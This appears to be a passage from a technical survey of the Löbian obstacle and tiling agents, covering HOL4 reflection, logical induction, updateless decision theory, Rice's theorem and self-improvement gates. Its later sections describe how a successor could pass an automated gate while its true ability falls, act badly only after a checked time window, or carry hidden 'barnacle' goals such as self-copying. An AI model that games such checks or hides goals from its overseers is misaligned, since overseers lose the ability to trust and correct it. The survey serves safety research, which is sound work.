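These arguments involve sentences about proofs about proofs, so mistakes would be easy to make. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out much of the mathematics in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL) that checks every step. They implemented model polymorphism, a version of Fallenstein's construction that Fallenstein and Soares had described in *Vingean Reflection*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had tried to model a proof system inside itself, and researchers who studied only the theory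 might misjudge which parts were hard to engineer.

Kumar had already done part of the work. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, had defined a copy of HOL inside HOL and given a machine-checked proof that the copy is sound, which means that whatever it proves is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar call the copy inner HOL and the original outer HOL. They wrote a program that takes a statement in outer HOL, builds its counterpart in inner HOL, and proves that the two have the same meaning. The program has about 1,800 lines, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof. Together, the two results give a machine-checked theorem of this form for nearly any statement φ:

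if inner HOL proves φ, then φ

By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to prove this. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. The assumption provides a universe of sets in which inner HOL's theorems are true, but it isn't available in inner HOL. If inner HOL also assumes one such cardinal, outer HOL has to assume two, and in general n + 1 for n, so the chain of successors is again finite.

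Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem by leaving the number of cardinals unspecified, as Fallenstein had done with κ. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. People need to justify trust in the proof checker only once if updates are not allowed to change the part that installs them. If updates can change that part, the justification has to work again for each new version.

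Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The original system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

HOL4 checked that whenever such a proof exists, the following is true:

for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

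The extra cardinal doesn't matter, because installing v counts as one update. If v is safe for t updates, the original system is safe for t + 1. So t + 1 cardinals are enough for t + 1 updates, which is the same ratio of one cardinal per update that v had to meet. Version v can then apply the same theorem to its own successor. To be sure that the line of successors is safe for any number of updates, people have to assume that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study.

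HOL4 checked the step that justifies one version's trust in the next. The operating system in the paper was only an illustration, and HOL4 didn't check one. Safe could stand for almost any relation between a number and a version. In a simple example from the paper, Safe(t, v) means that v is not the number right after t. Fallenstein and Kumar left a working self-modifying system for later, and MIRI's next goal was toy agents that reason this way inside a proof assistant.

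The practical work turned up difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement apply to many types of object. The program can't reflect statements about the universe of sets it uses to interpret inner HOL, because that universe can't contain a copy of itself.

The Milawa proof assistant already lets users replace its whole proof checker, but they must first prove that the new checker accepts only what the old one could have proved. The new checker can therefore be faster but not stronger. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested requiring instead a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. That could let a system improve its mathematics as well as its speed, but only as far as the old checker could prove the new mathematics sound.

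### Acting on what is assertible

Fallenstein's agents lose a step each time they rely on a proof. Weaver changed what the agent may conclude from the proof. He added to arithmetic the notion "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting φ. In his system, one may infer from φ that φ is assertible. He included no axiom for the converse, because "if φ is assertible, then φ" would guarantee every justification at once, including those that used the axiom itself.

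The system can then prove something close to its own soundness. It proves that each of its axioms is assertible and that its rules preserve assertibility. So it proves that everything it proves is assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. To avoid a contradiction, it also gives up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences about assertibility. For example, the system can refute the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". But it can't show that the sentence is not assertible, only that if it were, a contradiction would be assertible too.

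Suppose a machine acts on φ whenever it proves that φ is assertible. When its assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine knows that φ is assertible, so it can act. It can also act on the general statement "φ(n) for every n" if it proves that it can prove every φ(n), because each φ(n) is then assertible and, by one of Weaver's axioms, so is the general statement. The rule is safe if the underlying arithmetic is sound. Weaver shows that the system then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any number of layers.

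This works better for one assistant than for a long line of successors. If the successor acts when it proves that an action's safety is assertible, its parent can prove only that the safety is assertibly assertible, and each further generation adds another layer of assertibility. The designers could permit a million layers, since Weaver's result covers any number, but each agent would have to allow its successor one layer fewer than it allows itself. The successors' mathematics would stay as strong as the first agent's, but the permitted number of layers would eventually reach zero, like the number in PA+1,000,000.

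Like the split rule for rewrites, this rule also has the drawback that the machine follows it without being able to show that doing so is safe.

### Weaker beliefs and weaker arithmetic

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on self-referential sentences and three facts about provability, so another way to block the proof is to give up one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* does this for logics of knowledge and belief.

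The paper offers two logics. Both give up the third fact, which for beliefs is called positive introspection and means that when the agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. They keep the other two facts and the self-referential sentences. In place of positive introspection, one logic lets the agent believe φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The other requires only that its knowledge leave this possibility open.

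This does block Löb's theorem for belief, but it isn't enough for knowledge, because both logics still include the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know D. That statement is D itself, so we have proved D. The agent knows every theorem of its logic, so it knows D. This contradiction, called the knower paradox, doesn't use positive introspection, so avoiding it would require weakening the logics further.

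The repair for belief also isn't much use to an agent that acts on proofs, because all three facts hold for any T that includes PA. An agent with the new logic's beliefs would sometimes fail to notice what it believes, and the paper doesn't explain how such an agent would decide whether to approve a successor.

The logician Dan Willard constructed weak theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency, in a suitable sense. Gödel's theorem allows this because the theories don't include PA. They can prove particular facts such as 2 × 6 = 12, but not that every two numbers have a product. An agent that used such a theory could do the register task. But proofs about programs constantly rely on being able to multiply any two numbers, if only to encode one long proof inside another, so the agent would have trouble proving much about what a successor's program does.

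## Does the obstacle disappear when agents use probabilities instead of proofs?

A1 couldn't approve A0 because it couldn't rule out that PA proves 3 × 5 = 12. An agent that reasoned with probabilities wouldn't have to rule this out. In the register task, it would only have to be more than 98% sure that A0 would get the answer right.

Löb's theorem is also much less of an obstacle for such an agent. The theorem's proof combines other proofs without any loss of certainty, but combining uncertain statements can lose some. If φ → ψ and φ each have a probability of 99%, the probability of ψ may be only 98%, and a longer argument can lose more. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Armstrong didn't show that probabilistic agents tile, and a parent still needs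 some reason to trust its successor even when Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

An agent that reasons about successors like itself needs beliefs about beliefs, and these can be paradoxical. Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that always knows its own probabilities exactly can't consistently assign this sentence any probability. If it assigns less than 30%, it knows that the sentence is true and should assign it 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should assign it 0%.

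Christiano's way out was to let the system know its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as we like. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system assigns to φ. The system's language has a symbol for P too, so the system can also assign probabilities to sentences about P. Christiano's condition, which holds for all numbers a and b, is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

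In words, if the probability lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

Let G be Yudkowsky's sentence, which says that P(G) is below 0.30. If P(G) were 0.29, the system would be certain that P(G) was below 0.30, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.31, the system would be certain that P(G) was above 0.30, so P(G) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 0.30. At that value, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but the condition doesn't determine whether the system thinks it is below 0.30. The system can give a 30% chance to "slightly below" and a 70% chance to "0.30 or slightly above", which makes the probability of G 0.30, as required.

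Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this condition for every sentence at once. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive theory can't define truth for its own sentences. One of the authors considered the margin a minor drawback, because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

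The proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Roughly, any assignment of probabilities determines what a system with those probabilities should believe about them, and so determines a set of corrected assignments. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set of corrections, but it gives no method for finding one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he announced the result, and said it also came without a demonstration that a self-modifying agent could use it. The assignment also gives probability 1 to every theorem of the underlying theory, including those whose proofs are too long for any computer.

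A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement found a further problem when an agent has to act on such probabilities. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 10%", which therefore has a probability of 10%. Option A pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, and option B pays $5. Option A is worth $9 on average, so the agent should take it. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take B. Christiano's condition then does not constrain what the agent believes would happen if it took A, because the agent gives taking A a probability of zero. It may believe that H would probably be true, which would make A worth less than $5. So it takes B, as it expected.

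The system is also limited in what it can believe about its own good qualities, which matters because a successor of the same kind would share them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* states that the system cannot give positive probability to its own coherence together with an inner version of the reflection condition. The system can be certain of particular instances, but not of the general statement that covers every sentence. PA has the same difficulty with its own proofs.

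### A bet on a coin

MIRI's researchers used a bet to show why trust is in some ways harder with probabilities. A ticket pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails, so it is worth $30 on average. (They give $25, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A verifier that knows only that the coin is fair should choose the ticket over a certain $20.

Now suppose the suggester has seen the coin and proposes the ticket only when the coin landed tails. The verifier does the arithmetic correctly and gets $10 every time.

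The verifier overlooked the evidence in the proposal. If it takes this evidence into account, its probability of heads falls from 50% to zero, the ticket is worth $10, and it declines. But to use the evidence, it has to know how the suggester decides what to propose, and it may not be able to work that out if the suggester is much cleverer.

A proof that the ticket pays at least $10 would hold whatever the suggester's reasons for offering it. So once A1 accepts that T's theorems are true, it can rely on any proof A0 finds. It can't rely on A0's probabilities in the same way. If A0 is 99% sure that an action is safe, but A1 has seen evidence of danger that A0 hasn't, A1 shouldn't be 99% sure. A probabilistic parent therefore needs to know when it should replace its own estimates with its successor's.

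### A market in mathematical sentences

The definition of π determines whether its 10^1,000,000th digit is a 7, but someone who can't calculate the digit should say that the probability is about 10%. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one hasn't had time to compute. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because the theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for anything that the axioms settle.

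Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues dealt with this in *Logical Induction* (2016) by imagining a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true, and its price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs, and a slow theorem prover announces results one after another as they trade. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

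For example, let the nth sentence be "The sum of 2n ones is even." If the market kept pricing these sentences at 80 cents, a trader could buy a share in a new one each day and collect $1 whenever the theorem prover proved it. To prevent this, the inductor has to learn the pattern, so that its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 even if the theorem prover won't prove that sentence for years.

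A logical inductor also learns how to price paradoxical sentences. For the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 30 cents", the price on day n approaches 30 cents as n grows. This resembles Christiano's result, but Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm.

A logical inductor can learn some trust in its own mathematics. Let the nth sentence be "PA has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most 10^n symbols." If PA is consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches zero as n grows. In the register task, an inductor would eventually be more than 98% sure that A0 wouldn't find a proof of 3 × 5 = 12 within that length. This is weaker than believing that PA is consistent, because it covers only proofs up to a stated length, but A0 can only search through proofs it has time for.

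### Trusting one's later beliefs

These results concern the inductor's beliefs about arithmetic and proofs, which aren't enough for it to trust its own later conclusions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, begins with another property that isn't enough by itself. In the long run, the probability the inductor assigns to a sentence today matches the average probability it expects to assign to that sentence later.

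But suppose an agent thinks φ has a 50% chance of being true. It is sure that tomorrow it will have worked out the answer, but will assign φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The average of tomorrow's possible probabilities is 50%, the same as today's, yet the agent expects to be completely wrong.

It would be better to have something like this:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 95%) ≥ 95%

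In the probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ, an agent that learns it will later be more than 95% sure of φ should be at least 95% sure of φ now. No good reasoner can satisfy this principle for every sentence. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below 95%". If the agent learns that its later probability is above 95%, it knows that φ is false. Knowing exactly what its later self believes therefore lets the agent judge φ more accurately than its later self does.

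Logical inductors satisfy a version with a blurred threshold. Let w be 0 if the later probability is 95% or less and 1 if it is 96% or more, and let w rise evenly in between. The self-trust theorem says that, with an error that shrinks to zero over time,

E(w if φ is true, and 0 otherwise) ≥ 0.95 × E(w)

where E is the value that the inductor expects today. When the later probability is clearly above 95%, w is 1 and the formula has the same effect as the exact rule. For the troublesome sentence, the later probability settles very close to 95%, where w is almost 0, so the sentence hardly counts on either side.

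The theorem applies to an endless sequence of sentences that a reasonably fast program can write down, with the nth sentence judged on day n. For any margin of error, such as 0.1%, there is a day after which the error stays below it, but the theorem doesn't specify which day. *Logical Induction* warns that this day may be a very long way off, and the shorter paper describes the known bounds as poor.

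So an AI deciding whether to rewrite itself tomorrow learns nothing definite from the theorem. Demski and colleagues observe that an inductor can make a given kind of mistake any finite number of times, even a billion. We could raise the threshold from 95% to 99.999999999% to match the risk per rewrite that Fallenstein wanted, but this would help only after the error had shrunk below one part in 100 billion.

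The theorem also covers only trust in the same program on a later day, whereas a parent may want to trust a program with a different design. And a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. It doesn't choose actions, or even what to think about next.

### An agent that wouldn't gain from a rewrite

Demski and colleagues studied agents that do choose actions, and they defined trust differently. Under their definition, a parent trusts its successor if it doesn't prefer to modify the successor when it has the chance. The parent doesn't have to show that the successor is safe.

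Many agents don't trust themselves even in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss to guarantee that it would pay.

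An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it observed anything. It pays the $10 without rewriting itself. It seems to gain nothing by binding itself in advance, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem proving this.

Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, including how it will respond to everything it might observe. They assume the world is fair, meaning only the agent's outward behavior affects how well things go. For any policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behavior without the rewrite, and in a fair world the two are worth the same. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

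This is hardly trust, because the agent has worked out all its later choices in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle. An earlier version of UDT, UDT 1.0, is more realistic because it chooses one response at a time and doesn't know what its other responses will be.

But an agent using UDT 1.0 can miss the best outcome because it is uncertain about its own choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then presses one again. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. Since the same reasoning applies to both choices, it may earn $5 when it could have earned $10. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it always pressed green.

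Their main theorem therefore needs more assumptions. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent in the register task sets the first register today and the second tomorrow. It could also rewrite itself today so that it is bound to choose 6 tomorrow. The theorem assumes that:

- a rewrite changes only one of the agent's responses, and can't force another rewrite
- making the rewrite is worth the same as only pretending to make it, given that the agent would choose 6 anyway
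- the agent is certain that the choice it will make tomorrow, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair of choices for the two days
- the agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose
- if the agent knows only that tomorrow's choice will belong to the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew the best pair itself

The argument compares several expected values, with the forced 6 at the top:

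the value of rewriting itself to choose 6 tomorrow

= the value of pretending to do so, given that it chooses 6 tomorrow

≤ the value of the best pair of choices

≤ the value of the best ordinary choice today, given that tomorrow's belongs to the best pair

= the value of the best ordinary choice today

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than an ordinary choice. The same argument applies to any other response the agent might force on itself.

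### What the theorem assumes the agent knows

The last assumption in the list, Faith in Joint Argmax, is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player may know that she will pick the best move she can find, but until she finds it, she doesn't know whether it wins the game or only delays defeat. They concede that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Their agent needn't know its later actions, but it has to estimate their value as well as if it did.

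In effect, the theorem requires the agent to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it already knows. The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's probabilities could make these expectations consistent, but Demski and colleagues acknowledge that no feasible computer could calculate those probabilities.

The theorem's conclusion is also fairly weak. An agent with no strict preference for rewriting itself may still be indifferent between doing so and not, and could rewrite itself for no reason. And it leaves out the rewrites that MIRI most wanted to understand, those that make an agent better at reasoning. The agent in the theorem already chooses the best action by its own estimates so, unlike A1, it doesn't need a better reasoner.

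Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches, which they hope others will develop.

### Agents with time only for some of the thinking

Logical induction doesn't combine easily with updateless decision theory (UDT), although it is an obvious way to drop the assumption of logical omniscience. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done very little computation at that point. An agent that kept every commitment it would have made from those beliefs might never benefit from the logical facts it learns later, including basic arithmetic.

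To show what they would like instead, Demski and colleagues change the predictor's game. The coin may now be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is less than 10/11. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see. A good updateless agent uses new information unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they don't yet know how to achieve this.

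Another difficulty is that an updateless agent, to plan for what it may later believe, needs probabilities for sentences that describe its whole future state of belief. These sentences are much longer than any to which an inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for such long sentences, so that a change in probabilities works like learning a new fact. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and a few others would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem.

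They haven't proved a tiling theorem. Demski and Martín Soto had already found conditions under which a logical inductor could follow a version of UDT, but the version wasn't very good, and the work didn't lead to a tiling theorem either. Demski has also mentioned a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed note posted online in 2026, claims to go further. It argues that if the agent's trust in its later choice is wrong by some amount ε, its preference for rewriting itself is at most ε. It also argues that if the agent keeps learning from what happens, its average preference for rewriting itself falls to zero over time.

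Even if the proofs are correct, the average preference can be low while the preference on some days is strong. Suppose the agent's preference for rewriting itself is 1 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 on all other days. By day 1,000,000 there have been only seven days with a preference of 1, so the average is 0.000007, and it keeps falling toward zero. But there will always be another such day, and one irreversible rewrite could be enough for the agent to lose its goals.

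The note still assumes that each rewrite changes only one response and that the successor uses the same system of probabilities as its parent. It also requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices fit together or an agent that keeps trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often. In the register task, that agent would never stop trying 3 and 5, which would cost $1000 each time.

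### Demski's reasons, and what proof still offers

Demski has said he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic tiling results seemed likely to be strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Fallenstein's Löbian agents, for example, behave well only if they don't know the value of κ. Demski also thinks an agent is better described as maximizing expected value than as proving every action safe. He would rather start from the most reasonable assumptions possible, prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them, and then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's might help explain how agents cooperate.

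There is a good case for his view. An AI can't prove that a bridge will hold without relying on measurements of the steel, which are only probably right. Even in the register task, A1 had to prove that A0 was harmless and then guess whether it would be useful. An agent that can act only on proofs would have little basis for acting in most situations a real AI would face.

But an agent that maximizes expected value can accept a risk of error that a proof would rule out. If the agent is 99% sure of an answer in the register task, trying it is worth $9.80 on average, so the agent tries it. This is reasonable when a mistake costs $1000 and the agent can try again. Suppose instead that each attempt is a rewrite and a mistake permanently destroys the agent's goals. If each rewrite has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the goals have only about a 5% chance of surviving 300 rewrites. If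 the agent has a correct proof that each rewrite is safe, and the axioms are true, the risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

Demski could reply that the agent should count the loss of its goals as much worse than $1000. If it treats the loss as costing $2 trillion, it will risk that loss for $20 only if the chance is below about one in 100 billion, which is the standard Fallenstein wanted. But the agent's estimates then have to be accurate for probabilities that small. If it puts the risk at one in a trillion when it is really one in a million, it will wrongly make the rewrite. Neither the self-trust theorem nor the 2025 tiling theorem shows that an agent's estimates will be that accurate by the time it has to decide.

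A proof is also easier to audit than an expected value. A person can check a proof line by line without asking what evidence its author left out. To audit an expected value, she has to ask where the probabilities came from and whether, as with the coin, the system that supplied them had a reason to propose this particular action.

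## If Löb's theorem were no obstacle, what would still limit the checking of a successor?

If A1 had a fully satisfactory way to infer that an action is safe from the fact that T proves it safe, it could complete its argument and build A0. But it would still rely on A0's code being simple enough to analyse, on G covering everything that matters, and on the registers working as T's axioms describe. These conditions have nothing to do with Löb's theorem, and an agent that avoids the theorem by using probabilities also relies on them.

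### Programs that no checker can settle

A0 was easy to analyse because its changes to the registers had to pass a proof checker. A different successor might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it sets the registers to 3 and 5. Otherwise it keeps searching and leaves them at 0. This successor is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker that could determine whether it is safe would also settle the conjecture.

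The successor could run any other program in place of this search, and set the registers to 3 and 5 if that program stopped. A checker that was right about every successor could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the argument to properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can always finish with the correct answer about whether a program has it.

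As Fallenstein told Steinhardt, this difficulty is separate from the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when A1 wrote A0 and knows exactly how A0 will choose its actions.

The standard reply, which Steinhardt also gave, is that a checker can reject any successor it can't verify. Designers can also use a programming language in which every loop must state in advance how many times it will run, so that every program stops. They will lose some good successors this way, but Rice's theorem won't cause them to approve a bad one.

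### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out what this trade-off means for an AI whose changes must pass an automatic gate. The gate takes the current program, p, and a proposed replacement, q, and always finishes with a yes or a no. It could be a proof checker, a set of tests, or another AI that reviews the code.

Ideally, a gate would be both sound, meaning it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts every real improvement. The proof that no gate can be both uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

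Let p be a program that just outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair p and q, and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- if the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0
- if the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code, much as the sentence L referred to itself in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than p, and if the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement. Fallenstein had already used much the same trick in her exchange with Steinhardt, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

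Their second result goes further. Even a program that doesn't have to judge every proposal can't always pick one improvement from a list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and all the other proposals are copies of p. If the program picks the first proposal, that proposal isn't an improvement. If it picks a copy of p, or nothing, it has missed an improvement.

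Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a gate gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Another program could calculate how often the gate accepts across all possible coin tosses, and accept if it does so at least half the time. That program would be a gate that is always right, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct q, but q still exists, and a proposer can learn a lot about a gate from what it accepts and rejects.

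The program q is contrived, and a gate that refused it would lose very little. But a real successor might not need to be so contrived, because once it is running in p's place, it can detect that the gate accepted it without simulating the gate. The theorems don't cover gates that consult people. They also rule out only gates that are both sound and complete, so an incomplete gate could still be sound, and soundness matters more for safety.

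One sound gate accepts q only with a proof that q scores higher than p, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. As long as the proof system is sound, this gate accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A proof that q is better has to show that p scores 0. If p runs forever, this means proving that p will never output 1, and no single sound proof system can do this for every such program. The gate can still accept infinitely many other improvements. If Christiano is right that an AI needs only tens of major changes, it may find enough of them with proofs.

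### Checking within a time limit

A gate can have both properties if it evaluates programs by what they do within a time limit. Moser and colleagues' gate runs at most B candidates for at most T steps each, and counts only answers produced in that time. It can therefore test every candidate and pick an improvement if there is one. The program q no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole gate before answering. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

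But the gate is now right only about the score with the time limit. In another of their constructions, every change raises this score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
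| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version answers one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. The gate's score doesn't count slow answers, so losing them doesn't lower it. After five changes, each of which raised the score, the AI can do half of what it could do at the start. This happens even though no program here refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate.

They suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit, which would reveal the loss. But a proposer might learn when the longer evaluations happen, and this remedy leaves open how fast the true score could then fall.

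### Approximate trust for T steps

A time limit is also important in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that above some level of complexity a machine could build others at least as complex as itself. The paper conjectures that self-improving AI has a similar threshold. To keep improving without outside help, a system would need a complete description of itself that it could simulate, evaluate and modify. The paper describes a program that does this for T steps at a time, but finds no good evidence that present language models can.

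They accept that both Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle stand in the way. They respond to Rice's theorem by evaluating behaviour only over T steps. For the Löbian obstacle, they say their program needs only "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps. They don't define this trust or prove that their program could have it, so it isn't yet a solution.

It would be hard to turn into one. Suppose a successor leaves both registers at 0 for T steps and then sets them to 3 and 5. An agent that looked only at the first T steps would have no reason to reject it. Fallenstein's agents avoided this mistake only because they didn't know the value of κ. Zhang and colleagues' program stores T as a definite number in its code. The program also evaluates by simulating, and a parent that simulates its successor step by step gives up the Vingean principle.

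They do have a stronger result, that each rewrite will be the best available, but it requires replacing the evaluator with a Gödel machine's proof checker. Trust is then no longer approximate, and the Löbian obstacle returns. The result also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms, like those of Herreshoff's original theories, can prove false statements.

Another of the paper's theorems isn't true as stated. It is meant to show that no safety rule written into such a program's code is secure, because some series of rewrites can turn the program into any other. The proof swaps in a procedure that runs through every possible text and an evaluator that accepts everything. But under the paper's definitions, a program's present code determines its next version, so a program whose procedure for making changes always left the code as it was would never become any other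 program. The proof does show that a rule isn't safe merely because it is in the code. This is enough to support the paper's advice to keep the most important rules where the program can't write to them and to give people a veto over its changes.

Even if the conjecture is right, a complete self-description would not be enough to make a successor checkable, because Rice's theorem applies even to programs whose code is fully available.

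### Goals that the proof doesn't mention

Even if A1 knew exactly what a successor would do, it could still approve one that nobody wanted, because a proof about G guarantees only G.

Suppose A0 wants to achieve G and also to copy itself onto as many other computers as possible. It sets the registers to 2 and 6 and then makes a million copies of itself. The numbers still add up to 8 and multiply to 12, so the proof that its actions lead to G or ∅ is correct. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called extra goals like this one "barnacles". A1's rule doesn't remove them, so each generation can pass on its barnacles and add new ones while every successor passes every check.

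The designers could add "and makes no copies" to G, but they would have to think of copies first. They would also have to think of everything else a successor might want.

Goals that come in degrees leave a successor even more room to pass the check while doing poorly. In another example from the 2013 paper, an asteroid is about to kill all 7 billion people on Earth, and an agent approves any successor that does better than doing nothing. A successor that saves only 1,000 people passes. It might use the only large rocket to carry them to safety, when a different successor would have used it to push the asteroid aside. It could also spend any resources it didn't need for the rescue on its own goals.

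Fallenstein and Soares's verifier has the same weakness, because it accepts any suggestion that provably does at least as well as the fallback. A higher standard brings other problems. If the agent demands a successor that will save at least 6 billion people, but nobody can save more than 5 billion, it will reject every successor and everyone will die. If it demands the best possible successor, it has to compare each candidate with all the others, including some too clever for it to have thought of.

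In practice, the proof sets a minimum standard, and choosing among the successors that meet it requires something else. A bad choice earned nothing in the register task, but in the asteroid example it leads to almost 7 billion deaths.

### Correct proofs and faulty registers

A0's proof that choosing 2 and 6 is safe is about a mathematical description of the registers. If a loose wire makes the second register store 5 whenever A0 writes 6, the proof is still correct, but A0 loses $1000. This fault calls for error correction, as Fallenstein's cosmic ray did.

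A successor will usually also know things that its parent doesn't. Suppose that the two numbers must still add up to 8, but that a screen will show tomorrow whether their product should be 12 or 15. A0 has a camera and will read the screen. A1 has to decide today whether to build A0, so it can't know which product A0 will see. The most it can prove is something like this:

if A0 reads the screen correctly, then A0's action is safe

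To approve A0 without the "if", A1 must be able to infer "the product should be 15" from "A0 believes that the product should be 15". This inference resembles the step from □φ to φ but needs a different kind of support. Someone who believes the axioms of T has a reason to believe its theorems, but no axiom of arithmetic implies that a camera works, so A1 has to rely on evidence, such as how often cameras of this type have misread a number.

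A1 also can't test A0's beliefs by comparing them with its own. If A1 expects the product to be 12 and A0 sets the registers to 3 and 5, A0 may have made a mistake, or it may have seen a 15 on the screen. A parent that wants to benefit from what its successor learns has to trust it in the second case. So A1 needs reasons to think that A0's beliefs will match the screen, whatever the screen shows.

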